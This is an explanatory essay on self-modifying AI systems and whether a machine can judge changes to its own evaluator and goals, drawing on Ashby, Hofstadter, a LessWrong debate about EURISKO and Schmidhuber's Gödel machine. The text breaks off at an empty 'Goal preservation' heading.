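# Darwinian self-modification of AI systems: whether a machine can judge changes to its own top-level design

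## What it means for a machine to change and judge its own design

Self-modification in artificial intelligence means that a system changes its own program or builds a changed successor. Researchers have discussed this since the early years of electronic computers, and limited forms of it now work. Language models revise their own answers, train on text they generated, and rewrite parts of the software around them. All such systems need some way to tell a better version from a worse one. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, included this condition in a September 1966 article excerpted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and "some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one".

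If a machine can rewrite any part of itself, it can rewrite the part that recognises improvements, and it is unclear what could judge that change. Living things have evolved for billions of years without this problem because natural selection needs no judge, as variants that reproduce more become more common. Darwinian self-modification follows the same pattern, with survival determining which version of the machine remains. It is disputed whether a designed machine could work this way or must contain some part that it never judges.

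Much of the interest in the dispute comes from recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes a system better at producing the next. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in a review of a book on calculating machines (*Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, 1951) that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior "if the machine could do its own programming". Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave a fuller argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man. Since designing machines is such an activity, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that it would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how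 to keep it under control". The argument assumes that the machine can tell which designs are better, and in a 1998 email exchange Hal Finney asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, "better at what?" Good had touched on this gap in a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he asked when a machine "should reinforce itself". For a machine that sorts objects into classes, he suggested strengthening the sorting process if the objects in each class also resemble one another in properties that the process did not use.

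### The parts that could change

A hypothetical program has three parts: a solver, which works on a set of 100 puzzles; a modifier, which proposes changed versions of the solver; and a scorer, which counts how many puzzles each version solves. Version A solves 60. The modifier produces version B, which solves 70, so the program keeps B.

The three parts depend on an interpreter, which turns the program's text into operations, and on the hardware that carries out those operations. The program also has a purpose, which is separate from the three parts and perhaps above them. Any of these could in principle change.

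| Part | Its work | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Performs the physical steps of the computation | A faster processor |
| Interpreter | Turns program text into operations | A new release under which the same text has a different effect |
| Solver | Solves puzzles | B replaces A |
| Modifier | Proposes changed versions | It tries large rewrites as well as small ones |
| Evaluator (here the scorer) | Applies a standard to each version | It runs in half the time, or counts something else |
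| Goals | Fix what the program works towards | Speed takes the place of correct solutions |

The evaluator's row contains two different kinds of change. An evaluator is the mechanism that applies a standard, and a standard is the rule for deciding whether one version is better than another. A scorer that counts the same solved puzzles in half the time is a new evaluator with the old standard. It can be checked by running both scorers on A and B and seeing whether their counts agree. If the new scorer counts something else, it brings in a new standard, and agreement with the old scorer is no longer the test.

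The program's decision also depends on its rule for using the scores, which is to keep whichever version has the higher one. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey that sorts self-improving systems by nine design choices, lists the source of feedback, the type of feedback and the criterion for accepting a change as separate items. If the rule were changed to "keep any version that scores at least 50", the program would accept worse solvers even though the scorer hadn't changed. The scorer and the acceptance rule together form the program's top level, the part of a system that decides which changes to the rest are kept.

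Formal work on the subject has usually treated the bottom row of the table as fixed. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes models by Jürgen Schmidhuber and by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which an agent changes its own program but runs on "unalterable program execution hardware". The interpreter deserves more scrutiny than it gets, because a change to its rules may change how a scorer counts even if the scorer's own text stays the same.

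Working systems differ in which of their parts can be modified. Duan et al. (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, cite STOP and Hyperagents. In STOP, a program improver rewrites its own code while the underlying language model stays the same. In Hyperagents, both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that modifies it are editable. Duan et al. conclude that one has to record which component changes and which evaluation stays fixed. *Dalek* (2026) similarly describes research on recursive self-improvement as a loop of what changes, who evaluates it and how the result is retained. Without that record, "the system improved itself" could refer to a change in almost anything listed in the table.

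An agent's goals are the hardest part of its design to separate from the rest. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes an agent's policy, the rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far, from its utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. An agent may alter either. An agent with utility function u takes the action with the highest expected value according to u, so changing u also changes the policy. The paper adds that any change in future policy could also result from a change in the utility function.

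Behaviour alone therefore does not show what changed. If the puzzle program starts attempting nearly every puzzle and failing at many, the cause may be a careless solver or a new standard of success. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, proposes transfer tests to distinguish such causes. A change to the solver alone should leave the way the program learns new kinds of task about the same, but a change to the procedure that selects or updates solvers should alter how it learns many of them. Koch has not reported results from such an experiment.

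### Which scorer should choose between the scorers?

Suppose the modifier now rewrites the scorer to count puzzles attempted instead of puzzles solved. It also produces version C, which attempts 95 puzzles and solves 50. Version B attempted 80 and solved 70. Under the old scorer, B beats C by 70 to 50, and the program would reject C. Under the new scorer, C beats B by 95 to 80. Which scorer should the program use to decide whether to adopt the new one?

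One could use each scorer to rate both scorers, judging each by the version it would install. The old scorer counts puzzles solved and would keep B, while the new one counts puzzles attempted and would install C. Each scorer rates itself higher, because B solves more puzzles (70 against 50) and C attempts more (95 against 80). A third scorer that subtracts failures from successes would heavily favour the old scorer, since B gets 70 − 10 = 60 and C gets 50 − 45 = 5. But the choice to subtract failures needs justification as much as the choice to count puzzles solved or attempted.

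Most people will rightly feel that the choice is obvious, since puzzles are for solving, but that knowledge is not in the program. Someone could write it into the program as a goal, but the modifier could then change that goal like any other line of text.

Koch states the problem in general form. Let R be a rule in the system, M the mechanism that modifies it, N the criterion by which the system selects modifications, and W the state of the world. Then

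R(t+1) = M( R(t), N(t), W(t) ).

In the puzzle program, R is the solver, M is the modifier and N is the count of solved puzzles. N has to stay fixed as the criterion while M works, or there is no definite answer to which version should replace R. Koch calls this local evaluative closure, meaning that every determinate evaluation has a context that stays stable during the evaluation, though that context may later become a target for change.

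Koch's "evaluative lock" arises when the criterion N is itself up for replacement. If N authorises its successor, the old criterion has validated the new one, and in that sense N still governs the change. If some other criterion authorises the successor, one has to state what that criterion is and how it relates to N. Koch lists three ways in which criteria can still change. The environment may reshape a criterion without anyone deciding that it should. An agent may commit itself to an experience knowing that the experience will alter its preferences in ways it cannot foresee. Or a machine that can copy itself may try out a new criterion on an isolated copy and judge the results from its existing standpoint. In all three cases, there is still some context from which the system undertakes or judges the change.

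The argument is conceptual, and it shows only that something must stay fixed during each judgement. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the same thing must stay fixed during every judgement, which the argument does not establish.

Whether a machine modifies itself also depends on what counts as part of the machine. On Koch's account, a model does not modify itself when an outside training program adjusts it, but a larger system that includes the training program may. Likewise, when engineers alter a reward function or train a model on human ratings of its answers, the engineers are the ones revising the standard. If a programmer replaces the puzzle program's scorer, the program has not judged its own standard, and it is the programmer who has to justify the change. Koch finds no uncontroversial present-day example of an artificial system that revises its own evaluation criterion.

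Chen, Wang and Qu's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reaches a compatible result by classifying 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It defines self-improvement as a system's part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, "where 'better' is defined by some evaluator". About a quarter of the papers (318) concern evaluators and how to strengthen them, but nearly all of the 1,250 study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, with people auditing the outcome. Systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review are scarce. This is decent evidence that such systems are rare in published research, but not that they are impossible. The classification is rough because it relies on keyword rules and a single annotator, and it doesn't cover AI companies' unpublished work.

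### Selection without a standard

Natural selection produced eyes and wings without a scorer. Neither organisms nor their surroundings need to contain a rule for what a good organism is. Natural selection requires variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences), and differential reproduction (some variants leave more offspring because of those differences). The traits of the variants that reproduce more then spread through the population.

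Programs could be subject to the same process. Suppose the puzzle program has no scorer, and each version can copy itself onto whatever computers it can reach. In each round, a version of type D leaves three copies and a version of type E leaves two, and parents are deleted once they have copied themselves. If there is one of each at the start, after ten rounds there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of D and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of E, or about 58 to one. No part of the process counts solutions or copies. The ratio results only from the copying rates, so D could outnumber E without solving a single puzzle.

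This differs from pigeon breeding, in which the breeder applies a standard, such as keeping the birds with the longest tails. Darwin called this artificial selection and distinguished it from natural selection. Most software that engineers describe as evolutionary also uses artificial selection, since people choose the test that determines which variants stay. Koch points out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps selection criteria that people specified.

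Natural selection is also only a description of how populations change. The survival criterion adds that whatever persists and gets copied counts as better, without anyone judging it. This is a claim about value, so one can accept all of evolutionary biology and still reject it.

### The problem of the criterion

The question about the scorers is a version of an old philosophical problem, the problem of the criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism*, the criterion of truth was one of the core concepts of ancient scepticism. Sextus Empiricus set out the problem in the second book of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, where it is called the "wheel", and Montaigne revived it in the sixteenth century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* puts it as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? It seems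 that we need a method before we can identify truths, and that we need to know some truths before we can tell a good method from a bad one.

Roderick Chisholm, the American philosopher who did most to revive the problem in the twentieth century, recognised three responses, each with a counterpart in the puzzle program. A particularist starts from verdicts on cases. If B is plainly better than C, a scorer that ranks C first must be faulty. A methodist starts from the scorer and accepts its rankings. A sceptic holds that each starting point requires the other, so we cannot begin to choose between scorers. In Chisholm's view, all three beg the question. He sided with the particularists because he thought their approach at least allows a reasonable account of knowledge, but he still maintained that the problem "has no solution". In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), he even suggested that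 nobody has begun to philosophise until they have seen how unappealing the possible solutions are.

If a second scorer justifies the first, the same question arises about what justifies the second. This chain of justification either stops at a standard that no other standard judges, continues forever, or returns to an earlier standard. A machine's chain has to stop or form a circle, because an endless one would require the machine to finish infinitely many checks before it made its first change.

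Those who hold that a self-modifying machine must have a fixed top level choose to stop the judging at that level of the machine's design. The machine uses the top level to judge changes but does not judge the top level itself. In the puzzle program, the count of solved puzzles would be a standard that the modifier could not change.

Another way to stop is to let the machine judge every proposed change, including changes to its goals, by its current goals. The best-known proposal of this kind is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Under this rule, the puzzle program could change any line of its code, but it would reject the switch to counting attempts because that switch would not help it solve more puzzles.

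Some people defend this kind of circular judgment. In the method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person starts with a mix of beliefs and principles, revises or drops those that fit worst with the others, and continues until they all fit together. No belief or principle is exempt from revision. A machine might treat its standards the same way, using some to correct others while remaining able to reverse their roles later. Defenders of this approach have to explain how its result differs from a set of standards that agree with one another but are all wrong.

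Survival tries to avoid the chain of judgements by relying on an outcome instead, so neither scorer needs to be approved by the other. Versions with the old scorer and versions with the new one both go into use, and eventually one kind outnumbers the other. If people happen to copy programs that look busy, the version that attempts 95 puzzles and solves 50 may well be the one that survives.

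## The view that the top level must be fixed and cannot judge itself

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made an early and careful argument for preventing the puzzle program's modifier from changing the scorer. His argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

### Ashby on machines that improve their own organization

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued against the common belief that a machine or organism can change its own organization. He defined "organization" as the rule that determines a machine's next state from its present one. If S is the set of the machine's possible states, its organization is a function f from S to S, and f(s) is the state that follows s.

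Berrisford (2017) explains in *More on self-organisation varieties* that Ashby separated two processes that people call self-organization. In the first, separate parts become joined, as when a crystal grows in a solution, and Ashby did not find this puzzling. In the second, a system changes "from a bad way of behaving to a good", and he held that no machine can do this to itself.

A machine with three states, a, b and c, illustrates his reasoning. In state a it follows rule 1, which takes it to b. In b it follows rule 2, which takes it to c, and in c it follows rule 3, which takes it back to a. What rule 1 would do in b or c doesn't matter, because the machine follows it only in a. So although someone could claim that the machine changes its own rule, it always follows a single fixed rule that takes a to b, b to c and c to a.

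The change could instead come from outside. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* summarises Ashby's argument about this case. If the rule depends on an external input, the organization changes with the input, but the machine isn't organizing itself. If we count the input device as part of the machine, the larger machine still has one unchanging rule. Ashby concluded that a machine S can only appear to organize itself, and only when it is coupled to another machine. S is then self-organizing within the larger whole, and the "self" must include what had been an outside agent.

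A thermostat wired backwards turns the heating on when the room is warm. It cannot correct this, because the faulty wiring is the rule it runs on. An engineer could attach a second device that measures the temperature and swaps two of the thermostat's wires if the room goes above 35 degrees. The swap changes the thermostat from a bad organization to a good one, but the organization of the two devices together stays the same.

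Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, in the late 1940s. When its variables moved outside safe limits, an upper level reset the lower level's connections at random, repeating this until the variables stayed within the limits. In his introduction to the 2004 reprint of Ashby's paper, Jeffrey Goldstein stresses that the homeostat reorganized itself purely because of this random resetting and had no innate power of autonomous change. The upper level needed no information about how the lower level worked, but it depended on the limits, which no part of the homeostat could evaluate.

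Berrisford concludes from such cases that whatever changes a system from bad to good must have a sense of better and worse. It may change the system at random and favour whatever behaves better "in some pre-defined way", or it may be clever enough to work out a promising change. This is the view that a machine needs a fixed top level, but it goes beyond what the three-state example proves, because that example applies equally to any change of rule, including one from good to bad.

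Ashby also argued that no organization is good in itself, but only relative to an environment and to some criterion. One of his aphorisms was that every piece of wisdom is the worst folly in the opposite environment. For example, a thermostat that heats a room when it gets cold is well organized for a house in winter, but the same wiring in a room for freezing food would spoil the food.

Whether a change is an improvement depends on the machine's environment, so the machine can't judge the change by inspecting only its own program. This supports the case for an outside judge, but it also counts against making that judge permanent. If the environment changes, the limits that kept a homeostat safe may start to harm it, and a top level that nobody can revise will keep enforcing them.

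### The 1947 paper

Fifteen years earlier, Ashby had apparently argued the opposite in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947). He began by noting that many people denied that a machine could be "self-organizing". They thought that a determinate machine, one whose present state fixes what it does next, could not spontaneously change its internal organization. Ashby pointed to much evidence that the nervous system is a strictly determinate physical and chemical system and that it also reorganizes itself in ways that change behaviour.

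According to Shalizi, the 1947 paper already used "organization" for the rule from one state to the next. It showed how this rule can appear to change if some of a machine's variables are step functions of the others, which means that they stay constant for a while and then jump. A small example makes the mechanism clear. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and let s be a switch that is either +1 or −1:

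x(t+1) = x(t) + s(t)·x(t)/2

s(t+1) = −1 if |x(t)| is greater than 5, and otherwise s(t).

If x starts at 2 and s at +1, x rises from 2 to 3, 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1, then falls to 5.1, 2.5 and 1.3. Someone who records only x sees a machine that multiplies the error by 1.5 at each step and then, without outside interference, starts to halve it. Recording s as well shows that the same two equations apply throughout.

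So the two papers are compatible. In 1947 Ashby explained how part of a determinate machine can reorganize, and in 1962 he denied that the whole of it does. Neither paper explains why the reorganization should be an improvement. If we replace −1 with +1 in the second equation, a machine that had been steadying the temperature will begin to drive it away from the target once the error passes 5. The mechanism is the same with either sign, and whoever wrote the equations chose both the direction of the switch and the value that triggers it.

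Ashby also did not think that selection always needs a selector. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes him as saying that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". A ball rolling around a bowl, for example, passes through many positions but comes to rest only at the bottom. Shalizi thinks a related claim of Ashby's is overstated, because some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never settle. When a system does settle, it ends up in a state that resists change, which is not necessarily one that anyone would call good.

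### Hofstadter's unchangeable level

Douglas Hofstadter made a similar claim about minds in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), and Rutgers University's *Lecture 6 Quotes* collects the main passages. Hofstadter accepts that people change their mental rules, the rules for changing those rules, and so on. But he calls all of these "software rules" and adds that "the rules at bottom do not change". You can change the subject or style of your thoughts, but you can't make your neurons work in a way that neurons don't. The neurons are an "inviolate substrate" beneath a tangle of thoughts that modify one another.

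Hofstadter compares this to M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, in which a left hand and a right hand draw each other. Neither hand comes first within the picture, but the puzzle disappears when we remember that Escher, who is outside it, drew both. Hofstadter thinks we make the same mistake about ourselves when we notice our thoughts altering one another, forget the neurons, and feel that we have programmed ourselves.

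His example from computing is a program in LISP, a language in which programs can treat their own text as data. Such a program can rewrite its own structure. At the level of the interpreter, however, the interpreter is the only program running, and the rewriting is just a change in the data it works on. Ashby's point about the larger machine with one unchanging rule has the same form. Berrisford leaves open whether a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer) can change its own rules. The usual answer also has this form, since a universal Turing machine can rewrite the program on its tape any number of times, but the table of rules it uses to read the tape stays the same.

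The fixed level also lets Hofstadter stop a regress. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel had argued, in a version Hofstadter admits is a caricature, that no computer ever wants anything, because somebody else programmed it. To have its own desires, it would have to program itself from nothing. Hofstadter compares Samuel to the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue, who will not draw a conclusion until he has a rule permitting him to use the rule of inference, then another permitting him to use that rule, and so on. People and machines can still reason because their lowest-level rules are part of the hardware and "run without permission".

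This explains how a machine can get started without first checking an infinite list of rules, but not how it can tell better from worse. Hofstadter's unchangeable level carries out every judgement the system makes, good or bad, and doesn't choose between them. In the puzzle program, the scorer that counts solved puzzles and the scorer that counts attempts run equally well on the same processor. Similarly, neurons follow the same laws in someone who reasons carefully and in someone who is badly confused.

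The comparison with Escher makes it easy to miss that neurons, unlike Escher, have no standards. Escher chose what the hands would look like, and he presumably threw away sketches he disliked. If we read the comparison as an argument for a fixed top level, we assume that the bottom level of the system makes such judgments, when only the artist did.

Hofstadter's claim is also about what thinking alone can do. But a person can decide to have surgery or take drugs that change how their neurons work. Similarly, a program with the right permissions can write a new interpreter, install it and restart under it. Only the laws of physics cannot be changed this way, and they apply to every machine anyone could build.

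### Wallace's three objections

In 2009 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, proposed that its members rebuild EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. EURISKO searched for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply this search to its own heuristics. It reportedly won a wargame championship and designed good circuits. But Lenat never released the code, and the contributor did not know of anyone who had confirmed his results.

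Yudkowsky objected that EURISKO modified itself imprecisely, using whatever happened to work, and that this approach would be catastrophic if taken far enough. He wanted a precise theory of intelligence first, so that a machine could modify itself precisely. Russell Wallace, another participant in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), thought the fear misplaced because he considered "strongly recursive" self-improvement a figment of the imagination. He gave three reasons, each of which he thought sufficient.

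One reason was that whether a change is an improvement depends on the world as well as on the program. Wallace argued that even if a program found improvements to itself, it couldn't distinguish them from bugs. This is close to Ashby's claim that organizations are good only relative to an environment, but Wallace's conclusion is much stronger.

One critic in the thread answered that people can often tell a bug from an improvement, and that a machine can follow any procedure that does this. Version N of an AI could write version N+1, test it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the real one), and start it up only if it passed. Wallace replied that people don't find bugs by pure thought either. He agreed that such tests are promising for many purposes, but not for this one, because the most important ability of version N+1 is the ability to create version N+2. Testing that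 ability requires testing N+2, whose most important ability is to create N+3, so the testing never ends.

The critic replied that the recursion isn't necessary. Version N can test N+1 on other programming problems that N finds hard to solve but whose solutions it can check. Checking is often much easier than solving. A program that can't find the prime factors of a very large number can still confirm a proposed answer by multiplying the factors together. A weaker version can therefore test a stronger one, whose success on such problems is evidence about how well it would program its own successor. The evidence is weaker for abilities that are as hard to check as to exercise, such as judging which problems are worth solving. Version N also has to choose the test problems by its own standard.

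Wallace's next reason was that any significant AI program is the best work of skilled programmers, so a program would have to be at least as clever as they are to improve on it. Self-improvement would be irrelevant until someone had reached human-level intelligence by other means. The critic cited EURISKO as a counterexample. Wallace answered that its changes to itself were trivial, and that its important discoveries concerned a game whose rules Lenat had coded into it. Nobody had reproduced EURISKO's results, so they could not settle the matter. Wallace's objection is also about when a machine could improve itself. It does not bear on whether the top level must be fixed, because a machine of any ability might or might not have a fixed one.

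The remaining reason bears directly on the top level. Wallace held that any self-modifying system can change its upper layers constructively only because its lower layers stay the same, and that this is true "from engineering to biology to politics". This makes sense, because if a programmer changes a program, its compiler and its tests all at once and the result fails, it is hard to know which change caused the failure.

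The view that the top level must be fixed is doubtful as a universal principle, even in biology. The genetic code, by which cells translate genes into proteins, has changed, although it seems an ideal layer to keep fixed because a change to it would alter a great many proteins at once. In human mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, a sequence that elsewhere means "stop" adds an amino acid instead. Lower layers may only need to change more slowly than the layers above them.

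The critic called this the most reasonable of the three objections but thought it failed for software. A machine with precise specifications of its components could replace any of them with another that meets the same specification, so only the hardware would have to stay constant. The critic appealed to the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic under which a proposition corresponds to a type of program and its proof to a program of that type. The machine could swap one program for any other of an equivalent type.

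How much this guarantees depends on how much the type specifies. A program that sorts a list and a program that reverses it both take a list and return a list. To rule out the second, the specification has to require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. Wallace, who was working on this approach himself, agreed that it was promising. He wrote that, given a formal specification of an indexing algorithm, one could look for faster versions and prove that they meet it. But nobody could formally specify an intuitive user interface, because what is intuitive depends on people, who are not part of the program.

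The reply shows that no particular piece of code has to be permanent, but the specification and the proof checker stay the same during each replacement. If the machine replaces the proof checker next, it needs a specification of what a proof checker should do.

### The argument in steps

Ashby, Hofstadter and Wallace argue for different conclusions, but a defender of the fixed top level can combine their arguments with Koch's point about evaluation as follows.

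1. A machine improves itself only if something in it selects better changes over worse ones.
2. Whatever selects the changes applies a standard.
3. While the machine applies a standard to a change, that standard stays fixed and the machine does not judge it.
4. Therefore, at every step there is something fixed that the machine does not judge at that step.
5. Therefore, there is something fixed that the machine does not judge at any step.
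6. Therefore, the machine has a top level that it cannot judge.

Those who rely on survival reject the first two premises, because variants can spread without anything in the machine selecting them. If we grant the premises, step 4 follows but step 5 does not. A museum can have a guard on duty every night without any one guard being on duty every night. With F(x,t) for "x is fixed and unjudged at step t", the argument moves from ∀t ∃x F(x,t) to ∃x ∀t F(x,t), which is invalid.

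In a version of the puzzle program with two scorers, A and B, the premises can be true while step 5 is false of both scorers. The program stores five old solvers, and each scorer ranks them from best to worst. The scorers agree on a pair of solvers if they put the two in the same order, and five solvers make ten pairs. When it is A's turn to change, the program adopts a new version of A if that version agrees with B on more pairs than the old one did. Then it is B's turn to change, with A as the judge.

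| Turn | Judge | Change | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B0 | A0 becomes A1 | 7, then 8 |
| 2 | A1 | B0 becomes B1 | 8, then 9 |
| 3 | B1 | A1 becomes A2 | 9, then 10 |

Each judge stays fixed while it judges, as premise 3 requires. By the end of the second turn, neither of the original scorers is left.

A defender of this view can point out that the five stored solvers, the order of turns, and the rule that more agreement is better did stay fixed. The program could revise these too. On every tenth turn, it might try out a new acceptance rule on copies of itself and adopt the rule if both scorers prefer the solvers that result. The defender can then reply that the procedure for every tenth turn is fixed. By Ashby's argument, a reply of this kind is always available, because the whole program follows one function f from beginning to end if everything it can alter is counted as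 part of its state.

So something does stay fixed at every step, although that doesn't follow from step 4. But f describes everything the program does, including its mistakes, so it isn't a standard. A program that switches from counting solved puzzles to counting attempts is following its f, and so is one that refuses to switch. Since a machine can't depart from its own f, f can't be used to tell its good changes from its bad ones. The conclusion in step 6 requires a standard that is fixed forever, but Koch's argument only provides one that is fixed during a single judgement, and the rule in Ashby's argument is fixed forever but isn't a standard.

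### Hardware, evaluators and goals

The hardware is the best candidate for something that never changes while a program runs, but a program can still judge it. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give wrong answers to certain divisions. If you divide 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiply the result by 3,145,727, you should get back the number you started with. On the faulty chips, the answer was 256 too low. A program could do this calculation on the chip and detect that the chip was defective. It had to rely on the parts of the chip that worked, but it could test those with other calculations or compare the results with another processor's.

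The argument shows only that an evaluator has to stay the same while it is in use. The puzzle program can check a faster scorer against the old one and then discard the old one. If the new scorer also uses a new standard, the change has to be an improvement by some further standard, but the six steps don't require that further standard to be the same every time.

Goals matter to this argument only when they are the standard for judging proposals. A machine that judges every proposal by its present goals holds those goals fixed during each judgement, and it may well reject every proposal to replace them. That would depend on the content of the goals and would need a separate argument. The puzzle program's text contains no such goal, so the program cannot protect or judge its purpose.

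None of this shows that a level that is not being judged now can never be judged. Berrisford gives the example of two tennis players who stop their match, agree on a new rule and start playing again. They act in a higher-level system while they discuss the rule, and return to the lower one when they resume play. Berrisford insists that any one action belongs to one system or the other. Even so, the same two people both play the game and change its rules, and by repeating the process they could turn tennis into a very different game. The higher level here is something the players do for a few minutes, and they could stop again to reconsider how they agree on rules, much as some constitutions allow their own amendment clauses to be amended.

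A machine that can in principle judge changes to its own top level may still judge them badly. If scorers A and B both reward attempts over solutions, they can agree on all ten pairs without either exposing the error. Logic doesn't require a fixed evaluator, but this risk gives designers a practical reason to include one that the machine can't change, as Eric Baum did with the fixed auctioneer in his economies of competing programs.

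## The view that a machine can judge every change by its present goals

A machine might manage without a permanently fixed evaluator by judging each proposed change according to the goals it has at the time. It forecasts what will happen if it makes the change and what will happen if it doesn't, and rates both futures by its present goals. If U stands for those goals and E for an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, the machine makes change c only when

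E[U | c] > E[U | no change].

If a change would alter the goals themselves, the machine considers only what the new goals would lead its successor to do, and rates the result by its present goals. This resolves the deadlock between the puzzle program's two scorers in favour of the one already in use.

The machine can use the same comparison to judge changes to its solver, interpreter and hardware. It also accepts a scorer that counts solved puzzles in half the time, because this leaves more time for solving.

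### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out in detail how a program could prove a rewrite useful before making it. The program starts with two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm, and the other is a proof searcher. The programmer also supplies axioms, the statements from which every proof must start:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
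- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and the value of each input that counts as a reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms state whatever is known about how the world responds to the machine. This may be no more than a set of probability distributions that includes the right one.
- Initial-state axioms describe the contents of memory at the start, including the program itself.
- Utility axioms state the goal.

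The machine also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because it can include a routine that prints the whole program.

The standard goal is to collect as much reward as possible before the machine's life ends at time T. If s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment and r(τ) the reward at step τ, then

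u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

A programmer could choose another goal, such as the best result in the worst case, as long as the goal can be written as a formula.

The proof searcher runs "proof techniques", which are small programs that write proofs. A technique can add a line only by fetching an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory contains, so no proof can contain an invalid step. The searcher works in phases and allots time according to a probability it assigns to each technique in advance. Techniques with higher probabilities get more time, but every technique eventually gets some. For example, a technique with probability 1/8 gets up to one step in the third phase, two in the fourth and four in the fifth.

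A proof technique can also write a candidate rewrite. An instruction called "check" then looks at the last line of the proof to see whether it has the form of the target theorem:

u(state at t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at t₁ with the switch off).

The machine runs the rewrite if the switch is on. Otherwise, it continues with its present program, which will keep looking for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time too. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine turns the switch on.

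The machine only needs to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that this change is worth the short time it takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

### In what sense the rewrites are optimal

A machine that accepts the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. But according to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, running a rewrite that has passed the test has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another.

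Suppose the puzzle program has ten rounds left and version A solves 60 puzzles a round. The searcher has just found version B, which solves 70, and is one round away from finding version D, which solves 90. But this copy of B would delete the searcher. Switching to B gives 10 × 70 = 700 puzzles, while waiting for D gives 60 + 9 × 90 = 870. The target theorem is therefore false for this copy of B, and the machine cannot prove it from sound axioms. A copy of B that kept the searcher would give 70 + 9 × 90 = 880, so the target theorem would be true and the machine could switch if it found a proof.

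The proof of optimality is short because the comparison already accounts for later changes. The value of leaving the switch off includes everything the present searcher would find later, and the value of a rewrite includes the effects of all the further rewrites it leads to. Schmidhuber concludes that the levels of judging, judging the judge and so on "are collapsed into one".

The theorem's "global" optimality is relative to what this searcher, starting from these axioms, would otherwise find in the time remaining, not to every program that could exist. A slow searcher with weak axioms may therefore make an optimal choice among very poor options.

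### What a Gödel machine may rewrite

A rewrite can change the problem solver, the proof searcher and the test for accepting rewrites, but not the few items that only the hardware can change, such as the clock. The machine may replace its axioms with theorems derived from them if this speeds up its proofs. If the greatest reward comes from pressing one lever forever, it may delete the proof searcher. It may also build new hardware. For example, a machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it will do better if it spends the first ten building a faster computer.

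This freedom lets a Gödel machine remove any inefficiency that it can prove worth removing. The proof searchers in Marcus Hutter's earlier general problem solvers cannot change. Schmidhuber points out that such systems can never remove the inefficiency of their fixed part, which may slow them by a constant factor of far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is useful according to the present one. Schmidhuber considers a rewrite that installs a bogus utility function, one that would assign huge rewards in the near future. The machine would reject this rewrite because those rewards would add nothing to the reward as measured by the present function.

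The Gödel machine is a counterexample to the claim that every self-improving program needs some unchangeable software, because it has none. Its axioms are more of a weakness than its code, since a proof about a computer chip is reliable only if the axioms describe the chip correctly. On the Pentium chips that made errors in division, an axiom stating that division gives the right answer would have been false, and the machine could have proved that a harmful rewrite was useful. Replacing the axioms with statements derived from them would not remove the error.

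Observations could expose the false axiom, since the machine can add the contents of its memory as theorems. But if an observation contradicts an axiom, the system becomes inconsistent, and in ordinary logic the machine could then prove anything, including the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber proposes stating the axioms as probabilities to avoid this. If an axiom assigns a probability of 0.999 to a division being right, a wrong answer is surprising but does not contradict the axiom.

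The machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove. Some truths have no proof in a given system, as Gödel's theorem shows, but the machine will probably more often lack the time to find a proof. Schmidhuber replies that people are no better off when no proof exists. They can't prove the improvement either, but engineers adopt many changes because of test results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Löb's theorem raises the separate question of whether a machine can trust its successor's proofs.

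### Goal preservation

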